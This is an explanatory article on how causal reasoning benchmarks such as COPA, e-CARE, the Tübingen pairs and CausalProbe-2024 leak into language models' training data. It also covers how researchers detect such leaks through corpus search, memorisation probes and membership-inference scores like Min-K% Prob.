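# Training-data contamination in causal reasoning tests for language models

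## How a causal reasoning test gets into training data, and which dates matter

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Causal reasoning benchmarks test whether a model can tell causes from effects, work out what an action would bring about, and judge what would have happened if something had gone differently. Contamination is an overlap between a model's training data and a test. The training data may include the test questions, reworded copies of them, or the texts that the question writers worked from. A model can do well on a contaminated test by reproducing its training text, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did that or reasoned.

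Contamination also affects tests of mathematics and programming, but it is worse for causal tests because ordinary prose is full of statements about what causes what. The training data may therefore contain the answer to a test question even if it doesn't contain the test.

### Three kinds of causal question

The simplest causal reasoning tests ask for the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event. COPA, from 2011, has 1,000 questions with two options each, so the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 50%. A sample question on the test's home page, Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, asks whether a man broke his toe because of a hole in his sock or because he dropped a hammer on his foot. *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) also gives two options per question but has 21,324 questions. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it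 over a fire, and the options are that his fingers get burnt or that the block stays the same. Each question comes with a sentence explaining the answer, in this case that copper conducts heat well. People answered 92% of a sample of e-CARE questions correctly.

A second kind of test names two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asks which causes which. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) asks a model two yes-or-no questions about each pair, one for each direction. The Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a widely used collection, has 108 pairs with measurements of both variables. Language models usually get the names without the measurements, as *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out, so the task tests general knowledge of variables like altitude and temperature.

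The third kind states a causal model in the question and asks for a calculation. In an invented example, air pressure is low on 30% of days. A barometer's needle falls exactly when pressure is low. A storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. This description amounts to a structural causal model, which consists of variables (pressure, needle, storm), equations for how each depends on its causes, and probabilities for whatever the equations leave unexplained. One can ask three different questions about it.

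- **Observation.** The needle has fallen. How likely is a storm? A fallen needle means low pressure, so the answer is 80%.
- **Intervention.** Somebody pushes the needle down by hand. How likely is a storm now? The push carries no information about air pressure, so the answer is the overall storm rate, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, or 31%. Researchers write the action as do(needle = down), to keep it apart from merely seeing the needle down.
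- **Counterfactual.** Yesterday the needle fell and a storm came. Would the storm have come if somebody had held the needle up? Yes: the storm does not depend on the needle, and everything else about yesterday stays as it was.

In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) call these "seeing", "doing" and "imagining", after Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". They collected 39 datasets and tasks and found that many test only the lowest rung, "seeing". CLadder, a test that a program generates from causal models, covers all three.

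### From a web page into a model

*Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers build a model. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of each next word in an enormous collection of websites, books, news articles, academic papers and social media posts. Fine-tuning then trains the model on labelled examples of particular tasks. Finally, alignment uses human judgements of the model's answers to steer it towards the behaviour its developers want. Recent models follow the same plan. Anthropic describes the training data of its Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) as a mix that includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

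Software that collects billions of web pages for training data can also collect a test posted on one of them. Du and colleagues put e-CARE on the code-sharing site GitHub. COPA's home page offers both halves of the test for download, and since 2019 COPA has also circulated as part of SuperGLUE, a popular bundle of language tests. COPA's home page asks competitors to behave ethically because anyone can download the test half, but this request has no effect on automated collection.

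A model's training cutoff is the date up to which its pre-training data runs, according to the developer. It matters because text that did not exist when data collection ended cannot be in the data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic now lists June 2026 for its newest models, including Fable 5.2.

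A model can be trained on text from after its pre-training cutoff, because later stages of training can use later text. Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b*, a catalogue page for a model by Meta, gives September 2022 as the end of the pre-training data but says some tuning data runs up to July 2023. A test from the spring of 2023 therefore postdates Llama 2's cutoff but could still have been in its training data. A model's release date can't be used in place of the cutoff either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model came out on June 9, 2026, about five months after its data ended.

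Test questions can also get into training data when people type them into a deployed model and the developer later trains on those conversations. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, treat contamination after deployment as a separate category. Zečević and colleagues suspected a leak of their own test, which had 36 questions about everyday physics and 20 about chains of causes. GPT-3 answered 61% and 45% of them correctly, and GPT-4 later answered 92% and 100%. By then an early version of the paper was public, and the team had sent its questions through the company's interface under terms that allowed reuse. They said they could not prove a leak. Yang and colleagues remark of this case that outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved or had already seen the questions.

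### Degrees of contamination

A leak can be more or less complete. The copper question from e-CARE serves to show the range.

The most complete leak occurs when the training data contains the exact question with its answer, such as a file with the item about Tom and the copper block, both options, and the label marking the right one. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from a leak of the question's text alone. Training on the text without the label makes a model familiar with the question but doesn't give it the answer.

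A test question can also get into training data as a reworded copy. For example, someone on a homework forum might ask why a boy burned his hand while holding a copper rod in a flame, and someone else might explain. The post shares no run of words with the test question, but the problem is the same. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls two problems semantic duplicates if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Developers filter their data for test questions mostly by looking for shared strings of characters or words, so reworded copies pass through. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to reworded copies of programming problems they had found in the training data of Olmo 3, a model with open data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented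 Education* (2026) describes other remnants that can survive the removal of the original questions, such as fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and synthetic data.

The third degree is exposure to the source text. The e-CARE annotators started from general statements in a database called GenericsKB and invented cause-and-effect stories that each statement would explain. A model trained on GenericsKB has seen the fact needed to answer the question about Tom, but not the question itself.

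Finally, a model can learn the same fact as general knowledge, from sources such as physics textbooks, cookery pages and warnings on saucepans. This is not a leak, and removing it would remove most of what makes a model useful, but it can still replace reasoning. Source text is hard to distinguish from general knowledge in a commonsense test like e-CARE, since the fact that copper conducts heat appears on thousands of pages. The distinction is clear for a question about a particular event in last week's news, because few texts report that event.

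A test question that appears in the training data does not necessarily affect a model's answers. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) stress that whether a model memorises a passage well enough to reproduce or recognise it depends on the size of the model and how often the passage occurs. A model may not have memorised a question that appeared only once among billions of pages.

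### The three-date rule

Readers need three dates to judge what a model's training data could have contained: the source date, when the text behind a test question appeared; the release date, when the question and answer became public; and the model's training cutoff.

Suppose that on 10 March 2025 a local newspaper reports that a bakery closed because bridge repairs had cut off its customers. A test designer turns the report into a multiple-choice question, "Why did the bakery close?", and publishes it with the answer on 1 September 2025. Three models are then given the test.

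| Model | Training cutoff | Could it have read the article? | Could it have read the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | No | No |
| B | June 2025 | Yes | No |
| C | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |

Designers who check only the test's release date would consider model B uncontaminated, even though the article reveals the answer. Strictly, a test is post-cutoff only if all its source texts appeared after the cutoff of every model examined. In this example, the source texts meet that condition only for model A.

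Real tests fall into the same three rows. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) dates COPA's source material to before 2011 and GenericsKB, the source for e-CARE, to before 2020. It gives September 2021 as the cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo. COPA was public by then, so the model could have been trained on its questions and answers. For e-CARE, which came out in May 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo is in the same position as model B. It could have been trained on GenericsKB but not on the e-CARE questions, unless later tuning included them. It is in the same position as model A only for CausalProbe-2024, which Chi and colleagues built from news published in 2024. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, could have been trained on all of e-CARE.

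The rule establishes only whether a model could have seen the texts. The web crawl used to train Model C may have missed both of them. Model A may still pick the right answer, because a late source date keeps only the article out of its training data, and plenty of older writing explains that shops fail when customers cannot reach them.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly when it has not seen them and 95% when it has, and that 30% of the questions on a test were in its training data. Its score is

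0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95% = 49% + 28.5% = 77.5%.

The gain from the leak equals the share of seen questions times the gap between seen and unseen accuracy, which here is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. This gain can't be worked out from the score alone. A score of 77.5% could also come from a stronger model that had seen none of the test, or from a weaker one that had seen half of it and gets 60% of unseen questions right.

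On a test with two options, the score understates the inflation because a model can get about half the questions right by guessing. If a model guesses whenever it lacks the answer, a score of 70% means that it had the answer to 40% of the questions and guessed correctly on half of the remaining 60%. A score of 77.5% means that it had the answer to 55%. The leak therefore raised the score by about a ninth, but it raised the share of questions the model appeared to answer without guessing by more than a third.

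The sum also leaves out any gain on questions that did not leak, and there is evidence that such gains occur. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had never seen, whether the copies were exact or reworded. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies added 11.5 points to the seen half and 6.5 to the unseen half. Neither is a causal test, and the size of the effect varied from test to test. Still, comparing seen with unseen questions would not have revealed the contamination in the MuSR experiment, because scores on both were about 20 points too high.

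### Causal knowledge that is already in the text

Epidemiologists established long ago that smoking causes lung cancer, using large samples and carefully accounting for other differences between smokers and non-smokers. Their conclusion is now widely repeated. In Dolma, the public text collection used to train OLMo, Feng and colleagues counted "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. Across the relations they searched for in Dolma and a second public collection, the correct direction appeared on average 12 times as often as the incorrect one. A program that picked the more common sentence would therefore often be right, and the models tended to be more accurate on relations that their training text mentioned more often.

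Zečević and colleagues built a general thesis on this observation, starting from a theorem that observational data alone cannot settle what an intervention would do unless one adds causal assumptions. For instance, a table of needle readings and storms would look the same if barometer needles caused storms. Language models often answer causal questions correctly, which the theorem would seem to rule out, since they learn from text and never manipulate anything. Their explanation is that the text contains other people's causal conclusions. A model learns that altitude affects temperature from sources such as Wikipedia, rather than by measuring both in many places and analysing the figures. They conjecture that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and reproducing it suited the training objective. They call such models "causal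 parrots".

That strong claim has only partial support. By their own account, a proof would need three steps, two of them close to infeasible, so they tested only the third, whether models do return causal facts that the training text probably contained. The older models they tried were wrong so often that the paper calls them weak parrots. One of their results also fits the conjecture badly. They gave GPT-4 chains of causes among made-up things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", and with a few worked examples to follow, it answered every question correctly. Encyclopaedias contain no facts about what a Quab causes, so the model had none to recite from them. It may have learned the pattern of the argument from text (if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C), but applying that pattern to new cases is more than reciting a fact. *RAudit* (2026) still reports significant debate over whether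 language models understand causes or parrot them.

Others reply that recall is useful. Srivastava and colleagues observe that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so a model that had only memorised the literature could fill in the familiar part of a causal diagram and save a scientist time. In *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery*, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fed models' judgements into statistical methods that reconstruct such diagrams and got better results on commonsense benchmarks, especially for the direction of the arrows. Even Zečević and colleagues agree that models can be useful, describing them as a "head start" for causal inference.

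Recall can be useful, but it is not the ability these tests are supposed to measure. Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels: level 1 retrieves causal knowledge that the model has stored or finds in the question, and level 2 derives causal knowledge that may be new. They do not treat level 1 as inferior, since it is fast and often sufficient, but it fails on questions the literature doesn't cover. Srivastava and colleagues tested a language model on a diagram of 11 variables in Alzheimer's disease, taken from a recent study. They scored it by F1, which rewards finding true links and penalises false ones, with a maximum of 1. The model alone scored 0.54, and its suggestions combined with a statistical analysis of data scored 0.67.

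## Looking for test questions in the training data and in the model's memory

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a test is to search its training data for the questions. Few developers publish that data, so researchers often have to examine the model instead. They can ask it to reproduce parts of the test, or measure how much probability it assigns to the test's exact wording.

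### Searching the text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for very large text collections and used it to look for 24 well-known tests. Their index covers 46 terabytes. It includes the Pile, a public training collection from 2020; DCLM-baseline, a selection of web pages up to 2022; and recent archives from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. Checking one question takes three steps:

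1. Cut the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word.
2. Look up every string in the collection.
3. Work out what share of the strings occurs there at least once.

A question is "clean" if less than 20% of its strings turn up in the search, "dirty" if 80% or more do, and "suspicious" in between. A question with 25 strings is dirty if 20 of them turn up, even on different pages. The search covers the question but not the answer.

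The team publishes the results in Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a bulletin whose latest archive dates from June 2025. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for six of the tests.

| Test | Subject | DCLM-baseline | Archive 2025-21 | Archive 2025-26 (latest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 28.4 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 34.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
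| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 15.6 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.4 | 74.2 | 7.3 |

The rate for GSM8K was 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% in three successive archives. A low rate in one archive is therefore weak evidence of a low rate across all the archives a model was trained on.

None of the 24 tests is a dedicated causal test, although anyone can submit one for checking. The commonsense tests are the most similar, but their rates range from almost zero to about a third, which is too wide to estimate the rates for COPA or e-CARE.

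Some dirty questions appeared without their answers. Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the answer in the test's own format, and 10.9% appeared without the answer. In an archive from January 2025, 30.2% appeared without the answer. A few matches were false positives, nearly all from very short questions. For example, the CSQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a page of unrelated sample sentences.

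False alarms of this kind would be a serious problem for COPA, since a premise such as "The man broke his toe" is even shorter and could occur in any story. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter rule when it searched four collections for 82 datasets. It counted a question as contaminated only if all its parts occurred in the same document. For COPA, those parts would be the premise and both options, which are unlikely to appear together by chance.

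Exact search also misses altered copies of a question. Changing one word in the middle of the 25-string question alters about nine of the strings, so only 16 (64%) still match, and the question drops from dirty to suspicious. If the question is thoroughly reworded, the search doesn't find it at all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even a change of capitalisation can make their search miss a match. Dodge and colleagues avoided that problem in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) by ignoring capitals and punctuation, but their search still required the words to be the same.

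### Does the overlap raise the score?

Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), looked for test questions that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training data. They removed these questions, scored the model on the rest, and compared the result with its score on the whole test. A lower score on the remaining questions suggests that contamination had raised the model's score. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they removed 29% of the questions and the score fell by 3 percentage points. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they removed 45% and the score fell by 2.6%.

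*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied the same procedure to COPA for Google's model FLAN and found 91 of 100 questions clean. FLAN scored 88.0% on all 100 questions and 87.9% on the clean ones, which works out to 80 correct out of 91 clean questions and 8 out of 9 flagged ones. FLAN therefore did about as well on the flagged questions as on the clean ones. But nine questions are too few to reveal anything except a very large effect, because one more correct answer would have raised the flagged group's score to 100%.

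In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), Singh and colleagues compared several ways of measuring overlap between test questions and training data, using the Pile and the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They found no significant gain in COPA scores from contamination. They marked more than half the questions in 8 of their 13 tests as contaminated in the Llama data.

These are the best available results on COPA, and they are mildly reassuring about the older models they cover, but they don't show that COPA was absent from the training data. The comparison assumes that the clean and flagged questions are equally hard, which the Google team says nobody can guarantee. It also cannot detect a gain that spreads to questions the model has not seen, as happened when Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR.

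### Asking the model to complete a dataset

If the training data is private, a researcher can give the model part of a dataset and ask for the rest. Kıcıman and colleagues did this with the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), they gave the model the first columns of each row, including the row number and variable names, and asked it to fill in the remaining columns. GPT-3.5 filled in 58% of these cells correctly and completed 19% of the rows without error. GPT-4 filled in 61% of the cells correctly and completed 25% of the rows without error.

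Complete rows are better evidence of memorization than single cells. A model that knows altitude affects temperature could fill in the causal direction cell without having seen the file, but getting a whole row right from such knowledge is much harder. GPT-4 got the whole row right for about 27 of the 108 pairs, so some version of the dataset was very probably in its training data.

Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the usual test on the Tübingen pairs and found accuracies of 96% for GPT-4, 89% for GPT-3.5 and 80% for GPT-3. GPT-4 therefore gave the right direction for many pairs whose rows it could not reproduce. The survey concludes that memorisation has only a marginal influence on reasoning, but these figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A model may have learned a pair's direction from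 the dataset without being able to recite the rest of the row. It may also know the direction from another source, such as a geography textbook, in which case the leak made no difference.

Zečević and colleagues doubt that accuracy on these pairs means much. They quote the collection's creators, who do not guarantee that all the stated directions are correct. They also point to pair 85, which consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk that week. Protein content cannot affect which week it is, so anyone can work out the direction without knowing about cows or having seen the dataset. In their view, a high score on such pairs does not show that a model understands causation, or even that it knows causal facts.

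Their examples show that a correct answer can come from several sources, but their description of the results as "meaningless" seems too strong. Errors in the dataset could even be useful. If a model repeated a mistaken causal direction that no textbook supports, it would probably have learned it from the dataset.

Kasetty and colleagues also tested whether remembering pairs interferes with reasoning. For instance, they told a model that altitude causes temperature and that someone has now set the temperature from outside, then asked whether altitude still causes a change in temperature. The correct answer is no, because after the intervention temperature no longer depends on altitude. A model that recited the familiar fact would answer yes, so it should do worse on real Tübingen pairs than on random letters or mismatched variables such as age and temperature.

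GPT-4 answered all these two-variable questions correctly with each kind of name. GPT-4o scored 100% with letters, 93% with real pairs and 73% with mismatched ones. It thus had more trouble with odd combinations than with familiar facts. These results count against the idea that the models only recited the pairs, though each figure rests on just 15 sets of names.

KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, tried two other memory probes on a newer model, GPT-5.2. Their method, DMCD, has the model draft a causal diagram from the names and descriptions of variables, and then revises the draft with statistical tests on the data. They evaluated it on published datasets about a chemical plant, the exchange of energy and gases between land and air, and the monitoring of computer systems. The model might have seen the correct diagrams in the papers that contain them, so they checked in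 two ways:

- **Sentence completion.** They took a distinctive sentence from each paper, gave the model the beginning, and told it to draw on its knowledge of the causal discovery literature. The model produced plausible but wrong endings every time.
- **Dataset identification.** They gave the model the descriptions of a dataset's variables and asked which paper had published a causal diagram for them. It either could not name one or named a real paper that contained no such diagram.

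Both results are weak evidence against verbatim memory of the papers. One sentence is a small sample of a paper, and a model can know how the parts of a chemical plant affect one another without knowing who drew the diagram. Asking for the diagram by the dataset's name would have been a more direct test. KaPatel and colleagues then ran DMCD with neutral variable names, which tests the use of the diagram rather than memory of the paper around it.

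A model's failure to recite a text is generally weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. According to research cited in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), reliable memorisation takes 100 or more repetitions, so a question that occurred three times in the training data could affect an answer even if the model never recites it word for word.

### Measuring how probable the wording is

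A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text, so unusually high probabilities for a text may be a sign that the model was trained on it. Membership inference means estimating from such evidence whether a text was in the training data.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a widely used method called Min-K% Prob. It rests on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives very low probabilities, and a seen text contains fewer of them. The method therefore ignores the easy words and averages over the hardest ones:

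Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The sum runs over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues chose k = 20 after trying several values.

The table gives invented probabilities from two models for the sentence "The bakery closed because bridge repairs kept its customers away". It treats each of the ten words as one token.

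| Token | Model that has not seen the sentence | Model that has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| bakery | **0.01** | **0.04** |
| closed | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| because | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| bridge | **0.002** | **0.10** |
| repairs | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| kept | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| its | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| customers | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| away | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Twenty per cent of ten tokens is two, and for both models the two least likely tokens are "bakery" and "bridge". Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

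- not seen: (log 0.01 + log 0.002) / 2 = (−4.61 − 6.21) / 2 = −5.41
- seen: (log 0.04 + log 0.10) / 2 = (−3.22 − 2.30) / 2 = −2.76

A **high** average (closer to zero) suggests that the model has seen the text. A threshold of −4 would classify both cases correctly. The direction is easy to get backwards because the method selects the lowest probabilities and then checks whether their average is high.

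To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from 394 Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which the models they examined had probably seen, and 394 pages created after 1 January 2023, which the models could not have seen. They summarised the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, which means it ranked about 28 in every 100 pairs incorrectly. The best earlier method averaged 0.67.

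Detection worked better on larger models and longer texts, but the questions in causal tests are often short. The shortest WikiMIA excerpts have 32 words, while the COPA question about the broken toe has about 25, even counting both answer options.

### The problem with WikiMIA

All the seen pages in WikiMIA are at least six years older than the unseen ones, so a detector could do well by telling old text from new, without finding any trace of training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tests how well detectors perform when they rely on such differences and never use a language model.

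The simplest detector extracts the dates mentioned in a text and labels the text "seen" if the latest is before 2023. Another learns from part of WikiMIA which words are typical of seen and unseen texts, then classifies the rest. Das and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the unseen texts. At that setting, the date-based detector caught 52.3% of the seen texts and the word-based detector caught 94.7%. The best published method that did use a model, a refinement of Min-K% called Min-K%++, caught 43.2%.

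Min-K% may therefore detect more than dates, but success on WikiMIA cannot show that it does. Das and colleagues found the same weakness in all eight collections they examined, and narrowing the time gap between older and newer texts did not remove it. Research papers from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February 2023 to contain either "GPT-4" or one other telltale term. The problem also affects causal tests when researchers compare an old test with one written from later news, as Chi and colleagues did when they applied Min-K% to CausalProbe-2024.

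Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue more generally that calling a score suspicious requires knowing how often a model that had not seen the text would produce the same score. Measuring this would require retraining the model without the text, which outsiders can't do for a large commercial model. Testing the detector on newer texts is no substitute, since those texts differ in more than whether the model saw them.

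If a model reproduces a long passage of a test word for word, that is sound evidence of exposure, because it would almost never happen by chance. A test's designer could also draw a random identifier from a million possibilities and put it in the file before publishing. If a model later gives that identifier a higher probability than all the others, that is also sound evidence. Because the identifier was chosen at random, the chance of this happening without exposure is at most one in a million. This check is not possible for the Tübingen pairs or any other test already in circulation without a random marker.

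### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, gave up on judging single texts and asked whether a model had seen a dataset as a whole. Their method, CoDeC, works as follows:

1. Measure the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of one item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
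3. Repeat this for every item, and report the percentage of items whose probability fell.

Including an example from an unfamiliar dataset in the prompt usually helps the model, because it shows what the questions look like. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and may disturb what it has memorised. CoDeC uses this difference to detect contamination, and it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%.

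Comparing each item with itself is an improvement because it holds the item's age and difficulty constant. But the main evaluation still used unseen datasets from after the training cutoff, so the objection to WikiMIA still partly applies to the 99.9% figure. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues trained four models further on chosen datasets, and the CoDeC scores rose above 90% in every case. The texts' dates cannot explain the rise, since only the training changed. However, further training on a single dataset exposes a model to its texts much more heavily than a few copies among billions of web pages would.

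A model can also get a high CoDeC score on questions it has not seen. One model did so on unseen MMLU questions after training on other MMLU questions. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign, not as proof that the dataset was in the training data. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. For a causal test, CoDeC could thus show that a model is suspiciously familiar with the format and style of the questions, but not which questions leaked, if any.

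*Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) scores single texts. For each token, it measures the gap in log-probability between that token and the one the model rated most likely. It divides this gap by the spread of the model's log-probabilities, smooths the result over neighbouring tokens, and averages the stretches with the largest gaps. The method thus penalises cases where the model strongly predicted a different word. Its AUC on WikiMIA was about 0.78.

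Kwak and Kim also used MIMIR, a collection whose seen and unseen texts are closely matched. For one model, Pythia-12B, Gap-K% had an AUC of 0.75 on 64-word excerpts from WikiMIA but 0.59 on the Wikipedia texts in MIMIR. Min-K% fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Both methods lost most of their advantage over guessing on the matched texts. On this evidence, Gap-K% is a better detector than Min-K%, but neither could show conclusively whether a particular causal question was in the training data.

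Both new methods also need the model's token probabilities. Some commercial services don't release these, so outsiders can't always use the methods on the models whose scores they most want to check.

### What a positive or a negative result establishes

How reliable a detector's results are depends on how common leaks are. Suppose one text in ten was in the training data, and a detector flags 43.2% of seen texts and 5% of unseen ones, like the best model-based method on WikiMIA. Among 1,000 texts, it would flag about 43 of the 100 seen ones and 45 of the 900 unseen ones, so about half of the flagged texts would be leaks. About 57 of the 912 unflagged texts, or 6%, would also be leaks, compared with 10% of all texts before the check. Both results would be less reliable if the seen and unseen texts were closely matched.

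A match in a corpus establishes that a model was exposed to a test question if the match includes the distinctive parts of the question and the developer is known to have trained on that corpus. If the model's training data is private, a match shows only that the question was available to collect. If a model can reproduce a long passage of the question verbatim, that also establishes exposure, even without access to the corpus. Exposure does not prove that the model's score is too high, since the model may have been able to answer anyway.

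Negative results support weaker conclusions. An unsuccessful search rules out exact copies in the collection searched, but not reworded copies or the articles the questions were based on. A failed recall test shows only that the model doesn't remember the text well enough to reproduce it on request. When a model's training data is private, no combination of these checks can prove that the model hasn't seen a causal test, though the dates of the source texts can come closer to doing so.

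## A causal test written from news that appeared after training

To build CausalProbe-2024, Chi and colleagues collected news articles published after the training data of four language models ended, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn the articles into causal questions. All four models scored lower on these questions than on any of three other tests. Chi and colleagues concluded that language models answer causal questions mainly by retrieving what they have read. There is good evidence that the articles postdate the training data, but the conclusion is much less secure, because CausalProbe-2024 also differs from the other tests in several ways unrelated to training data.

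### From news articles to questions

The articles were published by the BBC and the *Guardian* between 1 January and 29 April 2024, and cover subjects including science, business, health, climate and world news. Chi and colleagues dropped any article longer than 15,000 characters because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process longer ones. Writing thousands of questions by hand would have been expensive, so they used language models to write them and produced three versions of the test.

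For the Easy version, they showed GPT-3.5 Turbo a sample from an earlier collection of causal questions, then gave it an article and asked for a summary and similar questions. The Hard version took four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the article.
2. It listed causes and their effects from the summary.
3. It made up false cause-effect pairs about the same events.
4. It combined true and false pairs into a question with several options.

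These two versions have 3,461 questions each, with one correct option per question. GPT-4o mini wrote the Multiple-choice version, in which one to four options can be correct, so a model has to judge each option separately.

One sample question concerns Nick Sandford, the mayor of Peterborough in England. In its two-sentence context, he has admitted using ChatGPT to help write his speeches, and the city council is considering an AI strategy and ethical guidelines. The model must choose what resulted from his use of ChatGPT. The options are more public engagement with civic events, more efficient speechwriting, an AI strategy, and ethical guidelines. The answer marked correct is more efficient speechwriting.

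Chi and colleagues removed garbled items with a program and read through the rest. They also recruited 17 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, and gave them 20 Hard questions. They kept the 13 who answered at least 80% correctly and rated the difficulty no higher than 7 out of 10. These 13 then answered 260 randomly chosen Hard questions, with three people on each. On 232 questions (89%), at least two of the three chose the keyed answer. The researchers did not check the Easy version this way.

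### What the models scored

The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, and lists its training cutoff under its name. CausalNet is a set of 1,000 causal scenarios that ChatGPT generated.

| Test | Options | LLaMA 2 7B (Sept 2022) | LLaMA 3 8B (March 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (Sept 2021) | Claude 3 Opus (Aug 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
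| e-CARE | 2 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | 3 | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe Easy | 4 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe Hard | 4 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

The numbers of options come from the sample questions in the paper. Both complete samples from CausalProbe-2024 have four options, and Chi and colleagues say its versions have analogous formats, so the chance level for Easy and Hard is 25%.

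The earliest article appeared four months after the latest of these cutoffs, so the pre-training data of all four models, like model A's in the bakery example, could not contain the articles or the questions. Chi and colleagues say the articles also postdate the models' releases, but Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 and LLaMA 3 in April 2024, so later stages of their training could have used some text from early 2024. Such a leak would have raised their scores on the news questions, so it cannot explain the low scores.

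### The argument from the fall

Chi and colleagues explain the lower scores by distinguishing level-1 reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge, from the slower level-2 reasoning, which deduces it. They took the idea from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

They argue that a model could do well on COPA and e-CARE by retrieval, because the texts behind those tests were probably in the training data, while the news of 2024 was not. News also uses everyday language with few technical terms, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't account for the lower scores. They conclude that the scores must have dropped mainly because the texts were new, as would happen with a model that can only retrieve.

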